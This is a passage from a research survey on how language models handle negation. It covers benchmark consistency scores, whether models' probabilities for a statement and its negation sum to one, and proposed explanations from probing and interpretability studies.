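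If this is correct, a low τ on SNLI is poor evidence that a model understands negation. T5's lead on the other tasks would also be in some doubt, because only T5 was trained on all the tasks together and so could have applied the shortcut from SNLI to the others.

To judge how much such shortcuts matter compared with the design of the model, Jang and colleagues calculate

(τ on the task − τ on SNLI) / (τ on the task − best τ on the task).

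The numerator is how much better a model does on SNLI than on another task, and the denominator is how much better the best model of similar size does on that other task. The denominator excludes T5 because T5 was trained differently. For BERT-base on BoolQ, the best model of similar size is RoBERTa-base at 43.5%, and the ratio is (87.2 − 15.9) / (87.2 − 43.5) = 1.63. The ratio was above 1 in all 18 cases calculated, and the paper concludes that shortcuts in the data matter more than model design.

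The calculation is weaker than it looks because it treats the whole difference between SNLI and the other tasks as an effect of the shortcut. SNLI also has about half a million training examples, many more than the others, and it has three labels, which lets some wrong changes of verdict count as consistent. The highest ratio, 15.3 for the model BART-base on MRPC, is high mostly because its denominator is small, since nearly all the base-size models did about equally badly on that task. Measuring the effect of the shortcut alone would require balancing the labels of the negated training examples and retraining the models.

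### Does the same verdict twice always mean a contradiction?

BECEL uses antonyms, and two opposite statements can both be false. Lukewarm soup, for example, is neither hot nor cold. BECEL's answer key is still correct because Jang and colleagues started only from true statements. If the passage says that the soup is hot, then "the soup is cold" is false, and the correct answers are yes and no.

But τ compares the model's answers with each other, not with the answer key. Suppose a model misreads the passage, concludes that the soup is lukewarm, and answers no to both questions. τ counts the pair as inconsistent, even though the model made one mistake about the passage and did not contradict itself.

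On three of the four tasks, it can be coherent to give the same answer for a sentence and its negation, even when the negation only adds a plain "not". A premise about the weather entails neither "A man is wearing a blue shirt" nor "A man is not wearing a blue shirt", so "not entailed" is a coherent answer to both. Likewise, a sentence can differ in meaning from both a second sentence and that second sentence's negation. Only BoolQ's questions with an inserted "not" form strict negation pairs, in which exactly one answer must be yes.

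How much this inflates the scores depends on how many of the same-side answers were rejections, which τ does not measure. The more accurate models can't have made many. A model that rejects both sentences in an MRPC pair must get the original wrong, because all the originals are equivalent. RoBERTa-large had an F1 score of 88.6 on ordinary MRPC items, so it presumably got most of the originals right. Most of its 84.2% must then be double acceptances, in which it judged that a sentence meant the same as another both before and after the reversal, which is incoherent on any reading of the pair. We can be less sure about BERT-base on BoolQ, because its accuracy was much lower.

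BoolQ has a different weakness, because its negated questions can sound like leading ones. For example, "Is the soup not hot?" invites the answer "yes, it is hot". This ambiguity may explain some of the cases on BoolQ where a model answered yes to both a question and its negation. It cannot explain the results on MRPC, where the edited sentence is a statement and most models did even worse.

### Editing the passage instead of the question

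CONDAQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, changes the passage instead of negating the question. Its passages come from Wikipedia and express negation in more than 200 ways, including prefixes ("illegal"), prepositions ("without permission") and verbs ("avoid"). BECEL, by contrast, relies mainly on "not" and antonyms. Crowdworkers wrote CONDAQA's questions about what the negated statement implies, and the answer to 97% of the test questions is "yes", "no" or "don't know".

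Answering these questions can take a lot of inference. For example, one passage reports that the US patent office ruled Edison's patent invalid because it was based on another inventor's work. The question is whether coincidence would be the most charitable explanation for the two men having the same idea. To answer, a model has to understand "invalid" and know that people disapprove of plagiarism.

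The best model on CONDAQA in 2022 was UnifiedQA-v2, with 3 billion parameters, after training on the dataset's own examples. It answered 73.3% of questions correctly and got all four versions of a passage right in 42.2% of groups. People answered 91.9% of questions correctly and got all four versions right in 81.6% of groups. GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, had no training on the task and got all four versions right in 1.3% of groups. Its accuracy on individual questions was 43.7%, lower than the 47.8% from always giving the most common answer.

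The gap between UnifiedQA-v2 and people is about 19 percentage points for single questions and 39 for groups, but some widening is normal for group scores. With independent errors, UnifiedQA-v2 would have got only about 0.733⁴, or 29%, of groups right, so it did better than that. The scores for pairs of passages suggest why:

| Original passage together with | UnifiedQA-v2, both right | People, both right |
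|---|---|---|
| a paraphrase of the negated statement | 72.8% | 93.7% |
| a change in what the negation covers | 55.7% | 86.5% |
| a version without the negation | 57.2% | 88.2% |

If its errors were independent, UnifiedQA-v2 would get both passages right about 54% of the time. It did much better than this only on paraphrases, which normally keep the right answer the same. On the other two edits, which usually change the right answer, its score was close to what independent errors would give. This pattern would be expected from a model that tends to repeat its answer whatever the edit.

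Ravichander and colleagues tested whether UnifiedQA-v2 still answered questions correctly when the scope of the negation in a passage changed. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, the model was right again 91% of the time when the correct answer stayed the same, but only 63% of the time when the correct answer changed.

Ravichander and colleagues also looked at 1,080 pairs in which removing the negation changes the right answer. UnifiedQA-v2 changed its answer in 43.5% of them. They see this as progress over the results for BERT, since the model responded to negation at least some of the time. That seems fair, but random guessing between yes and no would change the answer in half of such pairs.

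InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It got 20.3% of groups right after seeing a few examples with answers, and 27.3% when the examples also included reasoning steps.

### What newer models do

Models have since become far larger, and they now answer questions without special training for the task. Jang's doctoral thesis, *Developing Trustworthy Language Models with Consistent Predictions* (2024), extended the BECEL experiments to large language models. No model of any size or design was consistent in every test, which covered paraphrase and the other logical properties as well as negation.

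Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They used open questions rather than yes-or-no ones. For example, they asked a model "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. A model that answers "Madrid" to both has in effect accepted both "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain".

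The questions come from six existing benchmarks. Two test factual recall, two test reasoning about people and relationships, and two have questions about pictures. Yoon and colleagues negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and had GPT-5.6 Luna check the results for grammar, ambiguity and scope. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 pairs, mostly because "never" adds a claim about time. For example, a city that is not the capital today may once have been. They tested the models on about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs.

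The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer when the question was negated, counting only cases where the original answer was correct. Each figure in the middle three columns is an average of two benchmarks. Two of the models cannot process pictures.

| Model | Factual recall | Reasoning | Pictures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 71% | – | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 49% | 61% | 61% |
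| OLMo 3 7B | 56% | 52% | – | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 44% | 25% | 37% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models repeated themselves less. But GPT-5.6 Luna did worse overall than Gemma 3 27B, an open model, and on the text questions alone it did slightly worse than the small OLMo 3 7B. However, the models were not all scored on the same questions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 52% of the original questions correctly and OLMo 3 7B answered 32%, so GPT-5.6 Luna's score includes many questions that OLMo 3 7B got wrong the first time.

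When the models changed their answers, the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as another city or another colour, in 87% to 98% of cases. So they typically failed by repeating their original answer rather than by giving one of the wrong kind.

The six open models also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite from a person, since someone certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to avoid saying "Madrid". The result resembles the confident contradictions in BECEL, although the models and the task are very different.

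GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same, including when the answers were its own. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 examples and agreed with 98% of its decisions about repetition. All the answers in that sample came from Gemma 3 12B, so the check doesn't rule out a bias toward its own answers. A large bias seems unlikely, because it is easy to tell whether two answers such as "Madrid" are the same.

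The bigger worry is that the questions sound unnatural. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typo and give the answer the user probably wanted. Yoon and colleagues told their judge to check whether each question was grammatical, not whether it sounded natural. Ettinger's results with BERT show that naturalness can matter a lot. If some of the repeated answers are responses to what the user seemed to mean, they are not evidence that the model believes a contradiction.

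These numbers also don't show how the same models would do on yes-or-no questions. In Kassner and Schütze's artificial world, BERT usually filled the gap wrongly in sentences left out of its training, but it learned to label those sentences correctly as true or false. Similarly, a model that answers "Madrid" to the odd question about Spain might still answer "no" when asked whether it is true that Madrid is not the capital.

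## How close do models' probabilities for a statement and its negation come to summing to one?

Psychologists asked the same question about people long before anyone asked it about language models. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler predicted that people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement sum to about one, while those for three or more hypotheses that cover every possibility sum to more than one. For example, someone might give a football team a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of not winning, but a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 25% chance of losing.

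Both patterns can have a single cause. In a model of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, also apply to language models, a person imagines N cases, counts those in which the event happens, and mixes the result with a prior belief centred on 50%. If θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

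θN / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every probability towards 0.5. An event's probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and its negation's probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18. These still sum to one because the two probabilities move by the same amount in opposite directions. But for three outcomes, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.58, 0.34 and 0.18, which sum to 1.10.

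People were much less consistent in other data. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) analyses judgments from 553 Americans, which Huang and colleagues collected shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person rated how likely Donald Trump was to win a state and how likely Joe Biden was to win it. On average, the sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.248. The paper also cites several experiments in which people's probabilities summed to nearly one when the negation was explicit and the task was clear.

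This is consistent with support theory, which is about the average sum, where overestimates and underestimates cancel. The election questions named the rival candidate instead of using "not", so people had to notice that a win for Biden in Ohio meant a loss for Trump. A human baseline of 0.248 is probably too high for pairs that differ only by a "not".

### Early tests on language models

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic Coherence, Logical Consistency, and Bayesian Learning*, measured the coherence of token probabilities in a language model from before the chatbot era. A year later, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for written probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

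p(rainy) + p(cold and not rainy) − p(rainy or cold).

All four models' sums deviated from zero in much the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were close to zero, and sums with extra plus terms were above zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts this because each probability includes the same added term, β / (N + 2β). The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

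Zhu and Griffiths used "not" only inside combinations such as "cold and not rainy", so they did not directly test whether the models' probabilities for a plain statement and its negation sum to one. If the Bayesian sampler describes these models, those probabilities would sum to one on average, even though the models' judgments were incoherent.

Freedman and Toni tested directly whether models' probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to one, and the 2024 models did badly. GPT-4o wrote the uncertain claims and their negations, and Freedman and Toni checked them by hand. They tested the models on 400 pairs, except for GPT-4o, which they tested on only 100 because of the cost.

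Besides asking for a percentage and reading the probabilities of the number tokens, the researchers tried two methods meant to improve the answers. One added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. In the other, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against each of those arguments, and rated the strength of all of them. A formula combined the ratings into one score. The table shows the percentage of pairs whose probabilities summed to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10.

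| Model | Direct question | Step by step | Arguments | Number tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 93.2 | 72.0 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2 | 84.5 | 72.0 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5 | 78.8 | 77.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 82.2 | 73.5 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2 | 62.3 | 84.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 52.9 | 57.2 | 54.9 |

Even in the best case, the two probabilities' sum differed from one by more than 0.10 for more than half the pairs. The prompt explicitly allowed the models to give moderate probabilities when unsure, and a model that always answered 50% would have had a perfect score.

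Freedman and Toni think step-by-step prompting helped somewhat, especially for the smaller models. It did not improve complementarity, the requirement that the probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. The average share of failures there went from 72.1% to 72.7%. The argument method helped Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but made the first Gemma much worse. The two OpenAI models did best, though the comparison is not quite even because Freedman and Toni compressed the open models to save computing power.

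### A model built to output probabilities

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model run without step-by-step reasoning, with Jev, which the company TypeSafe released that month. Jev is designed to read a text and a yes-or-no question and return a probability instead of words. TypeSafe says it trained Jev by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions.

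Li and colleagues used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 of them, the model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it judges whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or a maybe to the paper's research question. Exactly one of the three labels is correct for each item. For every label, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and, in a separate request, "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave them 480 negation pairs.

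| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.10 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Yes to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| No to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's probabilities came closest to summing to one on average, but they aren't coherent. Their deviation from one is about five times Jev's noise floor of 0.013, so random variation between answers can't explain it.

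Qwen's written probabilities for a statement and its negation were far from summing to one less often than Jev's, but when they were, they missed by more, so Qwen's average miss was higher. About 70% of the numbers Qwen wrote were either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair with one of each sums to exactly one, but a pair with 0.95 twice sums to 1.90, a miss of 0.90.

The gap between Jev and the first-token readout from Qwen remained under every control that Li and colleagues tried. On the 253 pairs where the two systems gave S similar probabilities, the mean deviations from one were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. When labels whose negations are awkward double negatives were excluded, the deviations were 0.057 and 0.385. Discarded words such as "probably" don't explain the gap either, since "yes" and "no" together usually had about 97% of the first-token probability, and dropping the cases below 80% changed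 almost nothing.

Confusing test items don't seem to explain the deviations, because they should have made both models fail on the same pairs. The sizes of the deviations for Jev and the first-token readout had a correlation of only 0.18, even though their label probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.87.

Jev and Qwen also differed in how much their deviation depended on confidence. Jev's mean deviation was 0.142 when its probability for S was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's first-token deviation was about as large when it was confident (0.272) as when it was not (0.296). For the label "entailment", for example, Qwen's probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and 0.42 for its negation, so on average it rated both as more likely false than true.

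### Which questions the deviations come from

The table compares the average probability for each form of question with the coherent value. For the last row, Li and colleagues described the event "the label is not X" without using "not".

| Question | Coherent | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
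| "The label is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three single labels sum to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeds one on 159 of the 160 items. Jev therefore resembles people as support theory describes them, because its probabilities sum to nearly one for two complementary statements but are further off for three exhaustive ones. Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels sum to 0.71, whereas people's probabilities in such cases tend to sum to more than one.

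Li and colleagues attribute most of Jev's lean towards yes to the single-label questions, because their average is furthest above its target and the average for the "not" questions is almost exactly on target. The Bayesian sampler suggests a different explanation. If Jev pulls every probability towards 0.5, a single label that averages 0.380 should have a complement that averages 0.620. "The label is either Y or Z" averaged 0.624, close to this prediction, but "The label is not X" averaged 0.674, so the "not" questions would be the anomaly. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and Jev's internal design is not public.

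Support theory also predicts that "either Y or Z" will get a higher probability than "not X", because people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the ways it could happen. Both Jev and Qwen instead gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability.

### Two readouts of one model

Two readouts from the same Qwen model, on the same texts and 960 questions, leaned in opposite directions. The average probability for "the label is not X" was 0.50 by one readout and 0.71 by the other.

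It therefore makes little sense to say that Qwen itself is biased for or against negated statements. The two readouts disagree, so either at least one of them distorts the model's internal probability for a statement, or the model has no single probability to report. The readouts also involve different tasks, because one prompt asked for a single word and the other for a probability for each answer. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between a model's underlying ability and its performance under a particular phrasing or method of testing.

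With a threshold of 0.5, a pipeline that used first-token probabilities would reject both a statement and its negation in 41% of these pairs. One that used written probabilities would reject both in 2% and accept both in 10%. A correction that raised the first-token probabilities enough to remove their downward bias would make the written probabilities worse if applied to them.

The choice of readout also affects comparisons between models. Jev's advantage over Qwen is 0.229 with one readout and 0.058 with the other. Both differences are statistically clear, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly overestimate how much better the specialised model is.

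### How far the result generalises

Li and colleagues compared Jev with only one language model, a 27-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off. They acknowledge that larger models, or the same model with reasoning on, may be more coherent. They also tested only one version of Jev, on English texts that either model might have seen in training.

The lack of a paraphrase control is a bigger problem for Jev's result than for Qwen's. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its deviation of 0.064 on negation pairs. Li and colleagues also cite an independent test of Jev on sorting texts by topic, in which negation caused deviations of only 0.016, no larger than those from rewording a question. Jev's deviation on negation pairs could therefore be mostly sensitivity to wording. For Qwen's first-token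 readout, the two wordings differed by 0.106, far less than its deviation of 0.293 on negation pairs, so wording is unlikely to explain all of that deviation.

### Next-word probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had been trained to predict text but not to answer questions. They compared the probability of a word such as "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" and after "A Golden Retriever is not a". The word should be an acceptable continuation of exactly one of these phrases.

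A sensible next word can have a low probability simply because many other words are also sensible. To allow for this, they raised each probability by an amount that depended on how many plausible continuations there were. Call the adjusted probabilities a and b. Treating the two as independent, the probability that the word is acceptable in exactly one sentence is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

A pair passes if this expression is above 0.5, its value for an uninformed model that assigns 0.5 to both the statement and its negation. Subtracting 0.5 from the expression gives −2(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5), which is positive only when one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it. The test is therefore equivalent to the same-side test.

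Between 15.9% and 23.1% of pairs passed, depending on the model. Model size made little difference. The pass rate for Gemma 3 was 18.5% at 270 million parameters and 19.2% at 12 billion, and for Llama it was 23.1% at 1 billion and 22.7% at 8 billion.

These figures measure whether a word is a likely continuation, not whether a statement is true, so a model could fail a pair because it expected some other word in both sentences. The same objection applies to the fill-in-the-blank tests of BERT, which later learned to judge sentences that it could not complete. Still, the result suggests that learning to predict text, even at 14 billion parameters, doesn't by itself make a model's next-word probabilities reflect negation.

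### Near-perfect sums

At the other extreme, Imannezhad and colleagues found almost no deviation in GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it the election questions that Huang and colleagues had asked 553 participants. For each participant, they told GPT-5 to answer as a person of the same age, sex, education and home state. GPT-5 used its default reasoning setting and gave 78 whole-number probabilities per session.

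Across 1,659 pairs, the sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state differed from one by an average of 0.00004. The average for the human participants was 0.248.

In Montana, GPT-5 put Trump's chances 84 percentage points above Biden's on average, so it didn't get this result by answering 50% to everything. Knowledge of the 2020 outcome doesn't explain it either, because the probabilities came just as close to summing to one when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028.

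But the order of the questions made the task much easier than a normal test of negation consistency. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could always see its last seven questions and answers. When it rated Biden's chances in Ohio after rating Trump's, it could subtract the earlier number from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect this memory to have had only a minor effect, but they did not test this by varying it. Their result shows that GPT-5 treats the two outcomes as complementary when it can see its earlier answer, but not that its answers would sum to 100 in two separate conversations.

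GPT-5 was also less coherent on more complicated questions. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone. People did this in 58.5% of their judgments. A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation can therefore sum to almost exactly one while its other judgments violate the probability axioms.

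Andrews and Sarkar provide evidence that asking related questions together does affect coherence. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Their main test used 14 events that form seven complementary pairs, worded as "falls in" and "does not fall in". They normally asked each question in a separate session. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, about an event and its complement in the same prompt, its incoherence fell. Its incoherence rose when they paired events that were not complements, and nearly disappeared when they asked about all 14 events at once.

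The most impressive result for complementarity comes from the separate sessions. Andrews and Sarkar don't report a score for negation alone, but their profit measure limits how far p(S) + p(not S) can be from one. If the profit is c, all the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most c. Coherent probabilities for S and not S sum to one, so the sum of the original two is within 2c of one.

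For GPT-OSS-120B, the average profit was 0.0021, so the sums for its complementary pairs can't have differed from one by more than about 0.004 on average. This is far below any deviation in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and the model had no access to its earlier answers. At the other end of the range, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.199. The corresponding limit for its pairs is 0.40, but the actual deviation could be much smaller, because the profit could have come from other relations among the 14 events.

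Stock returns may be an unusually easy case, because a model can count how many of the 60 returns fell in the range and use the same count for both questions. It can't do this for a disputed claim about history. The coherence was also fragile, since an irrelevant note from the user, such as that their gut feeling was around 70%, could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold.

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B ran with default reasoning settings, while Li and colleagues switched Qwen's reasoning off. These results don't show whether reasoning caused the difference, because the models, questions and readouts also differed. Freedman and Toni compared the same models with and without step-by-step prompts and found no improvement in complementarity, though they tested older models and used a one-line instruction. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability,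 which links the probability of an event to its probabilities under different conditions. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and persistent incoherence was unrelated to how long they reasoned.

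## Why do models give inconsistent answers?

The models in these tests failed in different ways. BERT usually gave a negated question the same answer as the original. When Qwen's answers were read from its first-token probabilities, it mostly erred by rejecting both a statement and its negation. When it wrote its answers as numbers, it more often accepted both. A single cause is unlikely to explain all of these errors. Researchers have proposed several, and each would produce a different mix of accepting both statements and rejecting both.

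### The model registers "not" but makes too little use of it

In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues ruled out the possibility that RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, simply overlook the word "not". They used linear probes, small classifiers that can only add up a model's weighted activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) and compare the total with a threshold. After training on 500 sentences to tell "Germany is a member of NATO" from "Germany is not a member of NATO", such a probe classified 98% of 2,000 new sentences correctly. When the researchers replaced "not" with a random string of three characters, accuracy fell to 50%, so the probe wasn't just detecting an extra word.

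Next they trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. With RoBERTa, a probe trained on 1,000 sentences without "not" correctly classified 78% of new sentences without "not" but only 26% of negated ones. The 26% score means that the probe usually gave a sentence and its negation the same label, since random guessing on the negated sentences would have scored about 50%.

The activations therefore encoded whether the sentence contained "not" and whether it would be true without it, but not the combination of the two. A linear probe can't fully represent the rule that "not" reverses truth, and it reached only 64% to 68% accuracy when trained on sentences with and without "not". A small neural network, which can represent the rule, reached 85%. But the network may have combined the two pieces of information itself, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that RoBERTa combines them.

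RoBERTa did better when a sentence and its negation appeared side by side. A linear probe detected with 94% accuracy whether two adjacent sentences contradicted each other. This may be related to the finding that models are more coherent when both questions are in one prompt.

A probe shows what information a model's activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, intervened in the models. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared two answers, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but on 45% to 58% of the negated ones. The negation shifted the relative probabilities of the two answers in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough for the model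 to prefer the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another. In the later layers of these models, attention promotes words that commonly go with the rest of the prompt, such as "bird" with "fly". Blocking it from a certain layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts, but only to between 64% and 69%. These figures are probably a little optimistic because they are for the layer that worked best in each model. In copies of *OLMo 2* from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on before rising again, which suggests that the model picked up the shortcut from ordinary text.

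Yoon and colleagues found similar competing processes inside models asked to name a city that is not the capital of Spain. Negation weakened the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened others that promote an alternative, such as "Paris". When support for "Madrid" is strong, the weakening may not be enough to change the answer, which would explain why models most often repeated the answers they were most confident in.

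Training may teach a model to make so little use of "not" because a sentence and its negation can both appear in training text. Singh and colleagues point out that this can happen with "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America", because they are about different boys. In their toy example, two boys have different tastes in food. The table gives the probabilities that the next word is "fruits", "vegetables" or "meat", in that order.

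| | "The boy likes to eat" | "The boy does not like to eat" |
|---|---|---|
| First boy | 0.2, 0.3, **0.5** | **0.6**, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Second boy | **0.6**, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, **0.5**, 0.3 |
| Either boy, equally likely | **0.4**, 0.25, 0.35 | **0.4**, 0.3, 0.3 |

For each boy, adding "not" changes the most likely word. But a model that can't tell which boy a text is about should predict "fruits" with or without "not". It might then wrongly ignore "not" in sentences about Germany too, even though there is only one Germany. Singh and colleagues did not test this idea.

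If "not" has too little effect on a model's answers, the model should answer yes to both a statement and its negation when it judges the statement true, and no to both when it judges the statement false. A test with many false statements where the model almost never answers no to both would count against this explanation, as would a test with many true statements where it almost never answers yes to both.

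### Training text states few negative facts

In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) think that plain statements of negative facts are scarce, even though negation itself is common. They cite a count that found negation in 23% to 30% of sentences in general-purpose texts. But people rarely write that lions don't live in the ocean, for example, because hardly anyone thinks they do.

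One study tested several models on 4,000 commonsense claims, half true and half false. In one task, the model answered questions such as "Do lions live in the ocean?". In the other, it received the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and had to write a true sentence, which in this case meant adding the negation itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included ten examples.

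| Model | Questions, true claims | Questions, false claims | Sentences, true claims | Sentences, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 11B | 85.4 | 80.8 | 97.6 | 28.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 61.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.0 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| ChatGPT | 81.5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 78.4 |

Chen and colleagues call this mismatch a belief conflict, because a model could answer "no" when asked whether lions live in the ocean and then write "Lions live in the ocean". The original GPT-3 was an exception because, when given ten examples, it added too many negations and got only 31% of its sentences about true claims right.

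Two further results support their explanation. The three best models did worse on false claims whose keywords often appear together in ordinary text, and tended to write sentences such as "worms can eat birds". Adding negative examples to the prompt while keeping the number of positive ones fixed helped text-davinci-002 handle more false claims correctly without losing accuracy on true ones. Asking for explicit reasoning also improved accuracy on false claims, but reduced it somewhat on true ones.

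The evidence is indirect, because a model's response to a different prompt doesn't reveal what its training text contained. The experiment also provides little evidence about negation pairs, because none of its yes-or-no questions contained a "not". A correct answer to "Do lions live in the ocean?" doesn't show how the model would judge "Lions do not live in the ocean".

If scarcity biases a model against negative sentences, it should reject even the true ones. It would then reject both sentences about lions but get the Danube pair right, because there the negative sentence is false. Words that often occur together might have the opposite effect. "Worms eat birds" and "Worms do not eat birds" both contain the familiar pair "worms" and "birds", so a model that relies on familiarity might accept both.

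### Are larger models worse at negation?

Larger models memorise more of their training text, so they might be more prone to repeat its affirmative facts. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of this in *Language models are not naysayers*. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured the share of probability on a model's top guesses that went to listed wrong answers, such as "painkiller". The share was 0.08 for GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and 0.17 for GPT-3, with 175 billion. Some of the difference could be because GPT-J has learned fewer facts, since a model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to make this mistake.

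When models had to give a verdict, training them to follow instructions mattered more than their size. InstructGPT correctly judged 77% of negated items from the entailment task RTE, compared with 53% for GPT-3. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT had done well in a small trial.

The 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. The larger Gemma 3 models repeated their answers under negation less often than the smaller ones, and size made little difference to the next-word predictors that Richardson and colleagues tested. But larger models are not reliably better either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, which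 has a hundred times as many parameters, accuracy rose from 55% to 81% on affirmative questions but fell from 44% to 40% on negated ones. Ambiguous wording accounts for some of the errors on negated questions, as explained below.

### A lean towards yes or no

Hasan and colleagues designed their test to expose models that tend to give the same answer whatever the question. In a typical item, the model reads that a man called Savir must be at a party, then answers whether it is true that he will probably be there. The answer is yes, but if the model reads only that he might be there, the conclusion doesn't follow and the answer is no. Each question also has a negated version, such as "Is it false that...?", for which the answer key reverses the answer.

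A model's competence floor is the lower of two accuracies: its accuracy on questions where the right answer is yes, and its accuracy on those where it is no. A model that always says yes has a floor of 0, and one that answers by coin flip has a floor of 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The smallest Qwen3 model had an overall accuracy of 0.55, but its floor was 0.095 because it said yes to almost everything. Other models leaned towards no, including IBM's Granite 3.2 8B and the smallest Gemma 4.

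Some of the "no" answers are reasonable, though. Suppose we know only that Savir might be at the party. The answer key lists "yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", but "might" neither establishes nor rules out that he will probably be there. A careful reader could therefore answer no to both the statement and its negation. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, got almost everything right when asked whether a conclusion was "valid" or "invalid", for which the key is sound. It got 85% right when asked whether the conclusion was "true" or "false".

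The affirmative questions don't have this problem. On those alone, Claude Opus 4.7's floor rises from 0.57 to 0.87, but only 10 of the 29 models score above 0.5. So most of these models do have the lean, though it is probably overstated for some of the strongest. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results are about immediate answers.

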